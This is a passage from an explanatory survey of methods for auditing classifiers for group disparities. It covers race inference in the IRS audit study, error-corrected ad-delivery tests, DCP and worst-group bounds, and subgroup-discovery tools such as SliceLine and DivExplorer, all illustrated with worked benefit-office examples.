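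To test the method, Elzayn and colleagues trained models to predict who votes. For each of six states, they used data on 150,000 voters but looked up the race of only 1,500. Allowing for sampling error, the bounds always contained the true disparity, and they were on average 3.8 times narrower than those of Kallus and colleagues.

### Racial disparity in American tax audits

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024), by an overlapping team, applied the two estimates to the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which neither records race nor uses it to select tax returns for audit. The team studied about 148 million returns for 2014, of which the IRS audited roughly one in 185. They added first names to BISG because first names identify black Americans better than surnames do, and they used mortgage applications that recorded race to link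 first names to race. Name and address data were complete for 73% of returns, and for the rest the team used whatever was available.

The labelled sample consisted of about 2.5 million taxpayers matched to voter records in North Carolina. Both covariances were positive. Among taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being black, the IRS audited black taxpayers more often. Among taxpayers of the same race, it audited those with a higher estimated probability more often. Weighting should therefore underestimate the racial disparity in audit rates, and regression should overestimate it.

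The two estimates put the national gap between 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points, which means the IRS audited black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The wider bounds of Kallus and colleagues couldn't have shown even which group was audited more. The narrower result assumes that the covariances have the same signs in the rest of the country as among North Carolina voters, which is a much weaker assumption than that either covariance is zero.

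The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers, may explain some of the disparity in audit rates, but not all of it. The IRS audits EITC claimants more than most taxpayers, and black taxpayers may be more likely to claim the credit. But even among claimants, the IRS audited black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others.

To find out why, Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen returns to simulate other ways of selecting claimants. When the simulated system targeted wrongly claimed credits, as the main IRS program does, it selected black claimants more often than other claimants. When it targeted the most unpaid tax of any kind, it selected them less often. The claimants who owed most tended to be hiding business income, and they were disproportionately not black. Returns from black claimants more often appeared to break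 the rules on which children count towards the credit. Targeting total unpaid tax would uncover more of it, but each audit would cost more.

The study first appeared in January 2023. That September, the IRS commissioner told the Senate Finance Committee in a letter that internal work had confirmed the general findings (IRS, 2023). The IRS promised substantially fewer audits by post of EITC and similar claims. It also said it had changed how its risk scores used information about where children live and was testing two other selection methods. Treasury's Audit Disparities Subcommittee (2024) later noted that the IRS had stopped taking a fixed number of cases from a pool that changes during the tax season, and now picked the most productive cases as the season went on.

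The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found no evidence that the IRS had comprehensively reviewed the rules and filters in its main selection program, according to FedScoop's *IRS's AI system to flag returns for audit may include unintended bias*. In May 2025, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) reported in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) that EITC audits had fallen, but that the IRS had no results yet from its efforts to correct the disparity. Fewer EITC audits should narrow the overall gap, since GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) cites an estimate that these audits account for 78% of it. They wouldn't by themselves change the ratio among claimants, which depends on whom the IRS selects.

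### How wrong labels hide skew in ad delivery

*Bounding the Fairness of a Classifier Using Population-Level Statistics* (Sabato and Yom-Tov, 2026) observes that most methods for a missing attribute need individual records. Advertising platforms give outside auditors only totals. To test whether a platform shows job ads less often to black users, an auditor can buy two ads at the same time for the same audience and compare the black share of the people who see each one. Pairing the ads cancels out influences that affect both, such as who is online. The platform reports where recipients live but not their race, so the auditor builds an audience in which location indicates race. To build this audience, the auditor has to give each person a single race label and can't use weights.

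Imana and colleagues analysed how wrong labels affect such an audit. They assumed that half the audience is labelled black and half white, and that the platform responds to people's actual race. Under these assumptions, labelling errors always shrink real skew but never create skew where there is none.

The measured skew can shrink a lot. Suppose a platform shows the first ad to black users 20% less often than it would without skew, and to everyone else 20% more often, but delivers the second ad without skew. With correct labels, 40% of the first ad's recipients would be black, compared with 50% of the second ad's, a skew of 10 percentage points. With the North Carolina error rates at a cutoff of 0.5, the auditor would measure only 3.3 points. If the audience is 10,000 people and 6.5% of them see each ad, the test statistic drops from about 3.6 to 1.2, below the 1.64 needed for significance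 at the 5% level.

Rounding exaggerated disparities in the mortgage data because a neighbourhood's racial make-up also predicted its approval rate. Here it hides them, because whether someone sees the ad depends on their race and not on their label, so labelling errors mix the two groups together.

Imana and colleagues correct for this using the known error rates. From the numbers of recipients labelled black and labelled white for each ad, the auditor can solve for the overall delivery rate and the skew, then estimate how many recipients have the wrong label, move them to the right group and repeat the test. In the example, the corrected skew is 8.3 points rather than 10 because far fewer than half of the audience is actually black. In simulations with an audience of 10,000, the corrected test detected reductions in delivery to black users of between about 8% and 26% that the uncorrected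 test missed.

The correction is more convincing as an estimate of the skew than as a test for it. In the example, it multiplies the measured skew by about 2.5 and also magnifies the random variation in that measurement. But the test treats the corrected figures as though the auditor had counted them, so it overstates the evidence. This problem doesn't appear in the simulations because each simulated ad reaches exactly the expected number of people. With real ads, an auditor would need to use a larger standard error, and probably a larger audience too.

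### Objections to inferring race

Some objections concern consent. Imana and colleagues note that under European data protection law, inferred attributes may count as personal data that require consent, and an auditor who works from public lists often has no way to ask for it. In the tax study, only Treasury economists handled names and addresses, and the other researchers received anonymised results. This protected taxpayers' privacy but didn't give them a choice about whether anyone estimated their race.

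What the probability means also depends on how race was defined and who reported it. In the tax study, anyone who reported being Hispanic or multiracial counted as not black. One person often fills in the census for a whole household, so the method partly predicts what a householder would say about someone else's race.

The method also identifies some members of a group much better than others. It gives a probability near 1 only to people with distinctively black names who live in heavily black neighbourhoods. A high cutoff removes other black people from the audit, and weighting gives them less influence. If a classifier treats black people in mixed neighbourhoods differently, the estimate will largely miss the difference.

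The accuracy of the inferred probabilities matters most for the narrow groups that a search is meant to find. For young black claimants, the auditor can set w to 0 for everyone over 30 and to the inferred probability for everyone younger, but that probability must be accurate among the young, not just on average. Elzayn and colleagues found signs that their probabilities were roughly right for taxpayers as a whole but too low among EITC claimants, and they tried several ways of recalibrating them. Without such a correction, an auditor would underestimate how many claimants are black.

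## Estimating what share of the population is affected

The number of people a disparity affects can mean three things. It can be the size of the group the auditor has described, such as young single parents, who make up 600 of the benefit office's 10,000 honest claimants. It can also be the number of people the classifier treats differently because of the disparity. That number is smaller, about 140, because the classifier leaves most honest young single parents alone. A regulator who doesn't know of any particular group may instead want to know how large a badly treated group could be, which for the benefit office is about 1,130 honest claimants.

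### The group share and its margin of error

The auditor estimates the group's share by averaging w over the audit sample. If the auditor draws 1,000 honest claimants at random and 60 of them are young single parents, the estimate is 6%. With hard membership, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the estimated share and n is the sample size. Here the standard error is 0.75 percentage points, and the 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either way) runs from 4.5% to 7.5%, or roughly 450 to 750 of the office's honest claimants.

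That interval breaks down for very small groups. If nobody in the sample belongs to the group, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the group certainly doesn't exist. A group that makes up 0.3% of the population has about a 5% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000. Wilson's interval, a standard alternative, runs from 0 to 0.4% when a sample of that size contains no members of the group, and from 4.7% to 7.6% for the young single parents.

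With soft membership, the standard error is the standard deviation of w divided by √n. Suppose again that the office doesn't record single parenthood, and that 5% of claimants have w = 0.9, another 5% have w = 0.3 and the rest have 0. The share is still 6%, but the margin of error shrinks from 1.5 points to 1.3, because the estimate no longer depends on which of the sampled people are single parents. The smaller margin is valid only if the probabilities are right. If they are all a fifth too high, the auditor will report 6% when the true share is 5%, however large the sample. These intervals are also valid only if the auditor chose the group beforehand, since searching the same records for the worst group tends to exaggerate both its size and its disparity.

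### Reweighting a sample that differs from the population

Audit samples are often not random. Suppose 20% of the honest claimants are under 30, and the auditor, wanting plenty of young people, samples 500 of them and 500 older claimants. About 150 of the 500 young claimants will be single parents, so a plain average would put the group at 15% of the population. To correct this, the auditor weights each person by

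share of the person's category in the population / share of that category in the sample.

Young claimants get a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and older ones 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The 150 young single parents then count as 60 people out of 1,000, which gives the correct 6%. If membership is also soft, each person counts in proportion to this weight times w.

Sampling extra young people makes the estimate of this group's share more precise. The auditor already knows that 20% of claimants are young and only has to estimate what fraction of them are single parents, so the margin of error is about 0.8 points, compared with 1.5 for a random sample of the same size. But averages over all claimants generally become less precise. The 1,000 weighted records are about as informative as 735 equally weighted ones, according to the formula for effective sample size.

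Reweighting works only if the sampled people in each category resemble the unsampled ones. Fraud audits easily violate this condition, because an office learns who was honest mainly by investigating. For example, it might investigate every flagged claim but only one in 20 of the others.

| Honest claimants | Investigated | Flagged | Rate in the sample | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young single parents | 201 | 180 | 90% | 30% |
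| Everyone else | 1,249 | 820 | 66% | 8.7% |

The weights have to reflect how people got into the sample, so the auditor should count each unflagged claimant 20 times. The 21 unflagged young single parents then count as 420, and the false positive rate for young single parents is 180/600, or 30%. Weighting by age and family status instead would bring their share of the sample from 14% back to 6%, but leave their false positive rate at 90%.

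If the office never investigates unflagged claims, no weighting can make the sample yield a false positive rate, because every honest claimant in it was flagged. A regulator who wants to know that rate should require the office to investigate some unflagged claims at random. The American tax authority gets this kind of sample by auditing randomly chosen returns.

### How many people the classifier treats differently

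The disparity accounts for only about 128 extra wrong flags among the 600 young single parents, so a share of 6% doesn't mean that it led to wrong flags for 6% of claimants. In *Bounding the Fairness and Accuracy of Classifiers from Population Statistics*, Sabato and Yom-Tov (2020) proposed a measure of how many people a classifier treats differently. They later named it Disparate Conditional Prediction (DCP).

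They assume that the classifier has a baseline way of treating people, the same in every group, and departs from it for some people in each group. Take the honest members of one group, and let η be the fraction of them for whom it departs from the baseline. Then

group's rate = (1 − η) × baseline rate + η × rate among those treated differently.

Nobody can observe this split, and many splits would produce the same rates. DCP is the smallest fraction of the population that the classifier could be treating differently, given each group's rates.

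To find it, suppose the baseline rate is a and the group's rate is b. If b is higher than a, the fewest people deviate when the classifier flags every one of them, so that b = (1 − η)a + η. If b is lower, the fewest deviate when it flags none of them, so that b = (1 − η)a. Solving for η gives

η(a, b) = 1 − (1 − b)/(1 − a) if b > a

η(a, b) = 1 − b/a if b < a

η(a, b) = 0 if b = a.

The auditor multiplies each group's η by the number of honest people in it, adds up the results, and looks for the baseline that makes the total smallest. For the benefit office, some of the possibilities are:

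| Baseline rate | Young single parents treated differently | Others treated differently | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |
| 8.7% | 140 | 0 | 140 |
| 10% | 133 | 1,200 | 1,333 |
| 30% | 0 | 6,667 | 6,667 |
| 100% | 420 | 8,580 | 9,000 |

The smallest total is 140 people, so DCP is 1.4%. Using the average rate of 10% as the baseline gives a total more than nine times as large, because the classifier would have to exempt 13% of the other claimants from flagging to lower their rate from 10% to 8.7%. It wouldn't have flagged most of those people anyway.

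The auditor only needs to try the observed rates as baselines. For a fixed b, the graph of η(a, b) against a is concave (it bends downwards like an arch) on each side of a = b. The total over all groups is therefore concave between neighbouring observed rates, so its lowest value there is at one of the two rates. The ends of the scale, 0 and 1, never give a lower total than the lowest and highest observed rates. If the auditor also knows which claims were fraudulent, they can repeat the calculation for false negative rates and add the two totals.

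DCP is slightly higher than the count of 128 extra wrong flags because the classifier flags all 140 people who deviate, including about 12 it would have flagged at the baseline rate anyway.

An auditor can correctly estimate how many people are affected without identifying the group. If all the young single parents in the example are women, the false positive rate is 11.3% for women and 8.7% for men. Comparing only the two sexes gives η = 2.8%, and 2.8% of 5,000 women is again 140 people, but the comparison doesn't show that they are young single parents. If half the young single parents are men and half are women, the two sexes have the same rate and the comparison gives a DCP of zero.

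For a regulator, 140 is the minimum number of people affected. The classifier may well have applied a different standard to all 600 young single parents, each of whom had a 30% risk of being wrongly flagged. DCP also can't be used to identify which 140 people to compensate, because the split between baseline and deviation is only a way of counting.

### Differences, ratios and sampling noise

Sabato, Treister and Yom-Tov (2022), in *Fairness and Unfairness in Binary and Multiclass Classification*, compare DCP with measures based on the difference or ratio between groups' rates. A difference can be close to zero just because what the classifier detects is rare, and a ratio can grow without limit. With 50 regions, there are also 1,225 pairs of rates to compare. DCP is a single number between 0 and 1, on the same scale as the classifier's error, the fraction of people it misclassifies.

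They also argue that DCP would be high if a classifier misdiagnosed a rare disease twice as often in one group as in another, but their own formula gives a low value. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 has the disease, and the classifier misses 20% of cases in one half of the population and 40% in the other, with no false alarms. DCP is then 0.0125%, or 1 person in 8,000. It is large only as a fraction of people with the disease, at 12.5%. In their cancer experiments, they do divide by the number of cases, and an auditor of any rare outcome should do the same.

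Sampling noise also raises DCP. Suppose a classifier flags exactly 10% of honest people in each of 50 equally large regions, and the auditor samples 200 honest people from each. The observed rates will be off by about 1.7 points on average, and the DCP calculated from them will be around 4%, although the true value is zero. Sabato and Yom-Tov write that an error in the estimated distribution changes the measure by at most the size of that error, but here the change is more than twice as large. Before reporting a value like 4%, an auditor should simulate a fair classifier with the same sample sizes and see what DCP it produces.

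### Bounding unfairness and error from totals alone

Everything so far requires each group's error rates. Sabato and Yom-Tov (2026) show that an auditor can sometimes learn something from only three figures for each group: its share of the population, the percentage of its members who are truly positive and the percentage the classifier labels positive. For example, a health insurer might publish how many people in each state it considers at risk of diabetes, while government agencies publish how many people in each state have diabetes. Neither source shows whether the insurer identified the right people.

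In their simplest example, the population is divided equally between two regions.

| Region | Truly positive | Labelled positive |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 30% | 50% |
| Right | 70% | 70% |

In the left region, the share of people the classifier labels positive is 20 percentage points too high, so it must be wrong about at least 20% of people there. In the right region the totals match, so it could be right about everyone. The lowest possible overall error is therefore 10%. At that error, the false positive rate would be 20/70, or 29%, on the left and zero on the right, which violates equalized odds.

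Now suppose that the classifier is fair, with the same false positive rate f and the same false negative rate m in both regions. The positive labels in each region consist of false positives and correctly identified positives, so

0.7f + 0.3(1 − m) = 0.5 on the left

0.3f + 0.7(1 − m) = 0.7 on the right.

The only solution is f = 35% and m = 15%, which makes the classifier wrong about 29% of people on the left and 21% on the right, or 25% overall. The totals are consistent with both an unfair classifier with a 10% error rate and a fair one with a 25% error rate. If the operator advertises an error rate below 25%, a regulator can conclude, without seeing any individual records, that the classifier violates equalized odds.

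To explore the possibilities between these extremes, Sabato and Yom-Tov define the discrepancy

β × DCP + (1 − β) × error,

where β is between 0 and 1 and sets how much unfairness matters relative to error. They find the smallest discrepancy that the totals allow, and by varying β they trace a curve of the best possible combinations. In the two-region example, one end of the curve has 10% error and 10% DCP, and the other has 25% error and zero DCP. The real classifier can be worse than the curve but not better.

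The totals halve the number of unknowns, because they give an equation for each region that determines its false negative rate from its false positive rate. For any given baseline, only four possibilities per region need checking: the two ends of the range consistent with the totals, and the points where the region's false positive or false negative rate equals the baseline's. The baseline is a pair of rates, and a simple search over pairs could need about 10¹² points when the outcome is as rare as some cancers. Sabato and Yom-Tov prove that the search can be limited to a short list of pairs and one line for each region.

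### How close the bounds come

To see how much of the true unfairness this method detects, Sabato and Yom-Tov trained over 800 classifiers on records from the 1990 US census and compared people who worked in different states. They calculated each classifier's true DCP and compared it with the lower bound computed from the totals alone. The median lower bound was 48% of the true value for linear classifiers and 23% for decision trees, which split people into ever smaller categories. If the lower bound is that a decision tree treats 2% of people differently, the true figure could easily be 9%.

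Sabato and Yom-Tov also applied the method where nobody knew the true value. One set of classifiers labelled Bing users as having a certain cancer if they typed a phrase such as "I have" followed by its name. By comparing the totals by state with official cancer statistics, they showed that DCP was at least 12% of the number of actual cases for breast cancer and at least 35% for stomach cancer. If unfair treatment is weighted three times as heavily as error, the lowest possible weighted sum of the two per case is 0.23 for breast cancer and 0.42 for stomach cancer. They concluded that the lung cancer classifier was the most promising for further study. This is a sensible use of a lower bound, since it can rule out bad candidates with little effort.

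Their explanation of the results is weaker. Unfairness tended to be higher for cancers with higher costs of care (a correlation of 0.50), and they suggest that awareness and treatment may differ more between states when care is expensive. But with only about ten types of cancer, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance.

The method works poorly when two groups make up nearly the whole population. A fair classifier has two unknown rates, and each group's totals provide one equation. Two equations in two unknowns usually have a solution, so totals from two groups can seldom rule out a fair classifier unless the solution includes a rate below 0 or above 100%. A third group adds an equation that the same two rates must also satisfy. Sabato and Yom-Tov demonstrate the problem on the widely used Adult (income) and COMPAS (reoffending) datasets.

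| Data and attribute | True DCP | Lower bound from totals |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 5.1% | 0.5% |
| Adult, race | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| COMPAS data, race | 10.4% | 3.3% |

The Adult data record five races, but white and black people make up about 95% of the records, so the other three add little. Having so few sizeable groups is a serious limitation for discrimination audits, which often compare men with women or one large majority with one minority. A regulator can treat a high bound as evidence against a classifier, but a low bound isn't evidence in its favour. The method also needs reliable figures for the true outcome in every group. Disease registries provide them, but few benefit offices know the actual amount of fraud in each district.

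### Classifiers with more than two answers

When a classifier chooses among more than two classes, the kind of mistake it makes matters. If a hospital system mistakes a heart attack for a stroke, the patient may get care late, but if it mistakes one for an anxiety attack, the patient may get no care. Two groups could therefore have the same overall error rate while one receives far more of the dangerous mistakes. *Disparate Conditional Prediction in Multiclass Classifiers* (Sabato, Treister and Yom-Tov, 2025) extends DCP to these classifiers.

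The calculation applies the same function η to each possible answer and takes the largest result. Suppose that at baseline the system identifies 80% of heart attacks correctly and labels 10% as strokes and 10% as anxiety, while in one group the figures are 70%, 10% and 20%. The values of η are 12.5%, 0 and 11.1%, so the system treats at least 12.5% of that group's heart attack patients differently.

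Finding the best baseline is much harder with several classes, and Sabato and colleagues know of no efficient way to do it exactly. Instead, they calculate a lower bound on DCP from a formula and find an upper bound with a search that repeatedly improves a starting guess. The two bounds agreed almost exactly for seven of the 15 classifiers for which they report results. The widest gap was for a classifier with eight classes, where DCP was between 8.3% and 23.6%. Using the average of the groups as the baseline again gave misleading results. For one classifier with nine classes, it put DCP at 86%, although the best upper bound was 6.2%.

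### How large a badly treated group could be

DCP depends on the groups that the auditor chose to compare. The worst-group calculation of Li and colleagues needs only a minimum share α and the features Z that may define the group. It gives the highest average loss that any such group could have, and loss can be any measure of error. For honest claimants, we can count 1 for a wrong flag and 0 otherwise, so that the average loss is the false positive rate. If μ(Z) is the expected loss for people with features Z, the worst average is

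W(α) = min over t of { t + E[max(μ(Z) − t, 0)] / α }.

This is the average of μ(Z) over the worst-off fraction α of the population. Financial analysts call the same formula conditional value at risk and use it to measure the average loss in the worst fraction α of outcomes. The minimum occurs when t is the cutoff between the worst-off fraction and everyone else.

For the benefit office, with age and family status as Z and α = 10%, the cutoff is 8.7%. The rate for young single parents is 21.3 points above the cutoff, and this excess averages 1.28 points over all claimants. Dividing that average by 0.1 gives 12.8 points, and adding the cutoff gives the same worst rate as before, 21.5%.

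A regulator may find it easier to name an unacceptable rate than a minimum group size. Li and colleagues therefore also run the calculation backwards and find α*, the smallest share at which the worst average no longer exceeds a given limit. They call this a certificate of robustness. For the benefit office, any α above 6% gives W(α) = 8.7% + 1.28%/α, and solving for α gives the following certificates:

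| Highest acceptable false positive rate | Certificate α* |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0% |
| 25% | 7.8% |
| 20% | 11.3% |
| 15% | 20.3% |
| 10% | 100% |

Any group defined by age and family status with a false positive rate above the 20% limit can make up at most 11.3% of honest claimants. This maximum share is the certificate, and a low one is good because it means that only small groups could be badly treated.

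The 11.3% overstates the share of claimants whom the classifier treats badly. Of the roughly 1,130 people in the corresponding group, 600 are young single parents with a rate of 30%. The other 530 have the ordinary rate of 8.7% and are included only because the young single parents' high rate keeps the group's average from falling below 20%. The certificate also changes quickly with the limit, so a regulator should ask for the whole table. Otherwise an operator could choose the limit of 30% and report a perfect result.

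The choice of features matters just as much. If Z contains only sex, and both sexes have a rate of 10%, the certificate for a limit of 20% is zero and the classifier appears to have no problem. If Z contains every input that the classifier uses, an auditor can identify exactly the 1,000 wrongly flagged claimants and add unflagged claimants to form a group of almost 5,000 people with a rate above 20%, so the certificate is 50%. Because the same decisions can produce a certificate of 0, 11.3% or 50%, a regulator has to specify the features as well as the limit, preferably before the operator sees any results.

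### Estimating the worst case from a sample

The auditor doesn't know μ(Z) and sees only whether the classifier misclassified each person. The simplest solution is a plug-in estimator, which uses a model's predictions in place of the unknown values. The auditor splits the sample in two, trains a model on one part to predict the loss from Z, and applies it to the other part. The estimate of W(α) is the average of the highest fraction α of the predictions.

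Errors in the model carry over to this estimate. Li and colleagues therefore add the average difference between the actual and predicted losses among the people whom the model places in the worst group. In effect, the auditor uses the model to choose the group but measures the group's loss from the data. If the model predicts a false positive rate of 35% for the chosen people and the actual rate is 28%, the plug-in estimate is 35% and the corrected one is about 28%. The auditor then swaps the parts of the sample and averages the results, so every record contributes to both steps.

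If the model picks some of the wrong people, the corrected estimate tends to be too low, because the chosen group isn't quite the worst one. Li and colleagues prove that this error becomes negligible in large samples if the model improves fast enough, and they give a confidence interval. Their proof assumes that expected losses vary smoothly around the cutoff. The benefit office doesn't meet this assumption because it has only two rates, but with so few categories an auditor can just count. Li and colleagues' error bounds for small samples are proportional to 1/α, so they are twice as wide for groups half as large.

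Li and colleagues estimate the certificate from the uncorrected predictions, which can make a classifier look much safer than it is. Prediction models often pull unusual values towards the average. Suppose the model predicts a rate of 20% for young single parents and 9.4% for everyone else. The overall average is still 10%, but no predicted rate exceeds 20%, so the estimated certificate for a 20% limit is zero, although the true value is 11.3%. The corrected estimate of W(6%) would still be about 30%, because the model ranks young single parents highest. An auditor should calculate both and distrust a reassuring certificate if the corrected estimate contradicts it.

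### What the worst case adds to the average

In one experiment, Li and colleagues used the records of 4,788 patients to evaluate models that predict warfarin doses. Earlier research had found that a simple linear model did as well on average as more complicated ones. Li and colleagues checked whether this was also true for the worst-off patients, using all the recorded features as Z. They set the smallest share at 5%, about the size of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over. The linear model did about as well as its three competitors even at that size, which supports using it. But the loss for the worst-off 5% was as much as six times the average, whichever model they used.

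They also tested whether the worst case could predict future failures. Four neural networks classified satellite images by land use, and all were about 60% accurate on images from 2002 to 2013. DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss, but CLIP WiSE-FT, which builds on a network trained on 400 million captioned images, did best in the worst case over features such as region and year. On images from 2016 to 2018, CLIP WiSE-FT was 56% accurate, compared with 51% to 53% for the others. On images from Africa, where all four did worst, it was 38% accurate, compared with 31% to 33%. This is encouraging, but comparing four networks on one dataset can't show how reliable such predictions are.

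A regulator could use the method to set a rule that no group of 5% or more may have a false positive rate above 20%. The benefit office would break this rule, since W(5%) is 30%. It still wouldn't know whom to help, because the worst group is everyone whose predicted rate is above a cutoff. With more features than age and family status, that group could combine young single parents in one town with elderly widowers in another, leaving the office with a list of names but no description of what they have in common.

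## Searching tabular data for rules that describe the group

A rule such as "under 30 and single parent" gives the benefit office the description of the group that it lacks. If the records form a table with one column per attribute, a program can build rules from the column values and check how the classifier treats the people each rule covers. Data-mining researchers call this subgroup discovery, which means finding groups, described by rules, in which some outcome (here, a wrong flag) is unusually common.

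### How many rules a table contains

Suppose the office records three age bands, three kinds of family status, two sexes and four districts. A rule either picks one value of an attribute or leaves the attribute out, so there are 4 × 4 × 3 × 5 − 1 = 239 rules, not counting the empty one that covers everyone. Adding an attribute with nine values multiplies the total by ten. For such a search, *SliceLine* (Sagadeeva and Boehm, 2021) turned the 14 columns of the Adult census data into 162 possible conditions, which combine into roughly 200 trillion rules.

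The rules form a lattice, with everyone at the top, the one-condition rules below, and one more condition at each step down. "Under 30 and single parent" lies below both "under 30" and "single parent." Adding a condition can only remove people, so the group's size and its number of wrong flags never increase. The false positive rate can rise or fall. In the earlier example, 2,000 of the 10,000 honest claimants are under 30. Suppose 1,500 are single parents of any age. The rate is then 15.1% for the under-30s and 17.2% for single parents, but 30% for people in both groups.

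### Scores, minimum sizes and pruning

A search needs a score that weighs a group's size against how far its rate deviates from the average. A common choice is

shareᵃ × (group's rate − overall rate),

where the exponent a sets how much size counts. With a = 1, this is the signed version of the product that Kearns and colleagues use. With a = 0, only the gap matters.

Most searches also set a minimum support, the smallest share of the records a rule may cover. When a rule covers less than that, the program can drop it and all the narrower rules beneath it in the lattice. The program can also calculate the best result any rule narrower than the current one could achieve, and skip those narrower rules if that result isn't good enough.

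*DENOUNCER* (Li, Moskovitch and Jagadish, 2021) demonstrates this pruning on a model that predicts whether students will pass a Spanish exam and is right about seven of ten. The program looks for groups of at least three students for whom the model is at most 55% accurate. Such a group must contain at least 3 × 0.45 = 1.35 errors, so at least two. The model makes only one error among white students, so the program drops "white" and every narrower rule that includes it. It returns "Hispanic" because the model is wrong about two of the four Hispanic students.

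The example comes from 2020, when the International Baccalaureate exams were cancelled and a model assigned grades based partly on each school's past results. An auditor might well not think to list schools as groups, but a search over all columns includes them.

The program reports only the most general rule that fails the test. In the ten-student table, both errors about Hispanic students are for people in one postcode, where the model is wrong about two of three. The program never checks that narrower group because it has already reported "Hispanic."

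### Slice Finder

Slice Finder, the system that Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) describe in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, also stops at the first bad group. It measures how bad a group is by an effect size, which compares the group's average loss with that of everyone else:

effect size = √2 × (group's loss − others' loss) / √(group's variance + others' variance).

If a wrong flag counts as a loss of 1, the effect size for young single parents is √2 × (0.300 − 0.087) / √(0.210 + 0.080) = 0.56. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The formula doesn't include the number of people, so Slice Finder also runs a significance test (Welch's t-test, which allows for unequal variances) and adjusts for the number of groups tested.

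The search starts with one-condition rules. It returns those that pass both tests, adds conditions only to the others, and stops when it has as many groups as the user asked for. It ranks rules by fewest conditions, then largest group, then largest effect.

The threshold for the effect size can therefore determine which group the office is told about. The effect size is 0.26 for all single parents and just under 0.20 for all under-30s. With a threshold of 0.4, both rules fail, so the program combines them and finds the young single parents. With a threshold of 0.2, it returns "single parent" and never tests the narrower rule. The office then learns that the classifier wrongly flags 17% of single parents, although it wrongly flags the 900 older ones at the ordinary rate.

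Chung and colleagues tested the system by choosing groups at random and flipping the true labels of about half their members. The lattice search located these planted groups more accurately than a decision tree or clustering did. This is evidence that it finds large, crude faults, but weaker evidence that it would find a moderate disparity inside a group whose results already look slightly bad.

*AutoSlicer* (2022) instead keeps candidate rules in a queue sorted by p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large by chance. It limits the search by skipping groups below a minimum size.

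### SliceLine

Sagadeeva and Boehm object that Slice Finder's stopping rule can hide the most interesting groups. Their system, SliceLine, gives every rule a single score and finds the rules with the highest scores. For a group S among n people, the score is

α × (group's average error / overall average error − 1) − (1 − α) × (n / |S| − 1),

where α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on error as opposed to size. The full population always scores 0. With α = 0.5, doubling a group's relative error exactly makes up for halving its size.

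Sagadeeva and Boehm set α to 0.95 in most of their experiments. Young single parents have three times the average error and make up one in 16.7 claimants, so their score is 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 15.7 = 1.12. With α = 0.5 their score would be −6.8, and SliceLine would not return this group because it returns only groups with positive scores.

The search is exact: it skips a branch only when no rule in it could make the list. Suppose 700 of the honest claimants are widowed and the classifier flags 61 of them, the ordinary 8.7%. The default minimum group size is 1% of the records, or 100 people. At best, a narrower rule would cover 100 widowed people, including all 61 who were flagged. Even that group would score 0.95 × 5.1 − 0.05 × 99, or about −0.1, so the program can ignore every rule that includes "widowed" without looking at another record. As the program finds good rules, the score needed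 to make the list rises, so it can skip more branches.

SliceLine evaluates many rules at once by multiplying matrices. One matrix has a row for each person and a column for each condition, with a 1 where the person meets the condition. A second matrix has a row for each rule and the same columns, with a 1 where the rule includes the condition. Their product counts how many of a rule's conditions each person meets. For the rule "under 30 and single parent," a young single parent gets a 2 and an older one gets a 1. Everyone with a 2 belongs to the group. Another multiplication adds up each group's errors.

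On the Adult data, SliceLine took 5.6 seconds to search rules of up to three conditions, and no setting took more than 68 seconds. A search of 192 million advertising records, with rules of up to six conditions, took about 42 minutes on a computer cluster. But when many columns are strongly correlated, even long rules cover many people, so pruning removes few rules. Sagadeeva and Boehm had to stop at three or four conditions on two such datasets, and on a third where thousands of single conditions met the minimum size. The results for these three datasets are therefore exact only for rules up to that length.

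### DivExplorer

In *Looking for Trouble*, Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis avoid choosing a weight. Their tool, DivExplorer, lists every rule above a minimum support, along with its divergence, which is the group's rate minus the overall rate. Young single parents have a divergence of +0.20 and a support of 0.06. DivExplorer finds the rules by adapting algorithms that retailers use to find products customers often buy together, and it usually finishes in seconds.

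On the COMPAS data, where the overall false positive rate is 8.8%, Pastor and colleagues first required a group to include at least 10% of defendants. The highest rate, 30.8%, was for African-American men aged 25 to 45 with more than three prior offences. In a later paper, *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification* (Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, 2021), they lowered the minimum to 1.75%, and the highest rate was 68%, for men under 25 with more than three prior offences.

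That 68% is based on very few people. Support counts everyone in a group, but the false positive rate uses only those who didn't reoffend. The published rate and test statistic are consistent with a group in which about 22 people didn't reoffend, 15 of whom COMPAS rated high-risk. An auditor interested in false positives should therefore apply the minimum size to the number of people in the group who didn't reoffend.

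To work out which conditions matter most in a rule, DivExplorer uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. It adds the conditions one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the divergence. For young single parents there are two orders:

| Order | Credit to "under 30" | Credit to "single parent" |
|---|---|---|
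| "Under 30" first | 5.1 points | 14.9 points |
| "Single parent" first | 12.8 points | 7.2 points |
| Average | 8.9 points | 11.1 points |

The credits add up to the full 20 points, but they don't show that either condition does harm by itself. Neither does in this example, because the classifier treats older single parents and other young people like everyone else. "Single parent" gets more credit only because there are fewer single parents than people under 30, so the 600 young single parents shift the single-parent average more.

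In the COMPAS rule for men aged 25 to 45, the number of priors contributes the most, followed by race, while sex contributes little. DivExplorer also finds conditions that reduce a disparity, which a search that stopped at the larger group would miss. African-American men have a false positive rate 6.2 points above average, but for those with no prior offences the gap is 0.9 points.

Pastor and colleagues also average a condition's effect over all the rules it could join. To test this measure, they generated 50,000 records with ten binary attributes set by coin toss, and planted errors in the records where the first three attributes were equal. No attribute had a noticeable divergence on its own, but the averaged measure identified the right three. On COMPAS, being African-American scores almost as high on this measure as having more than three priors.

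### Why the tools put different groups first

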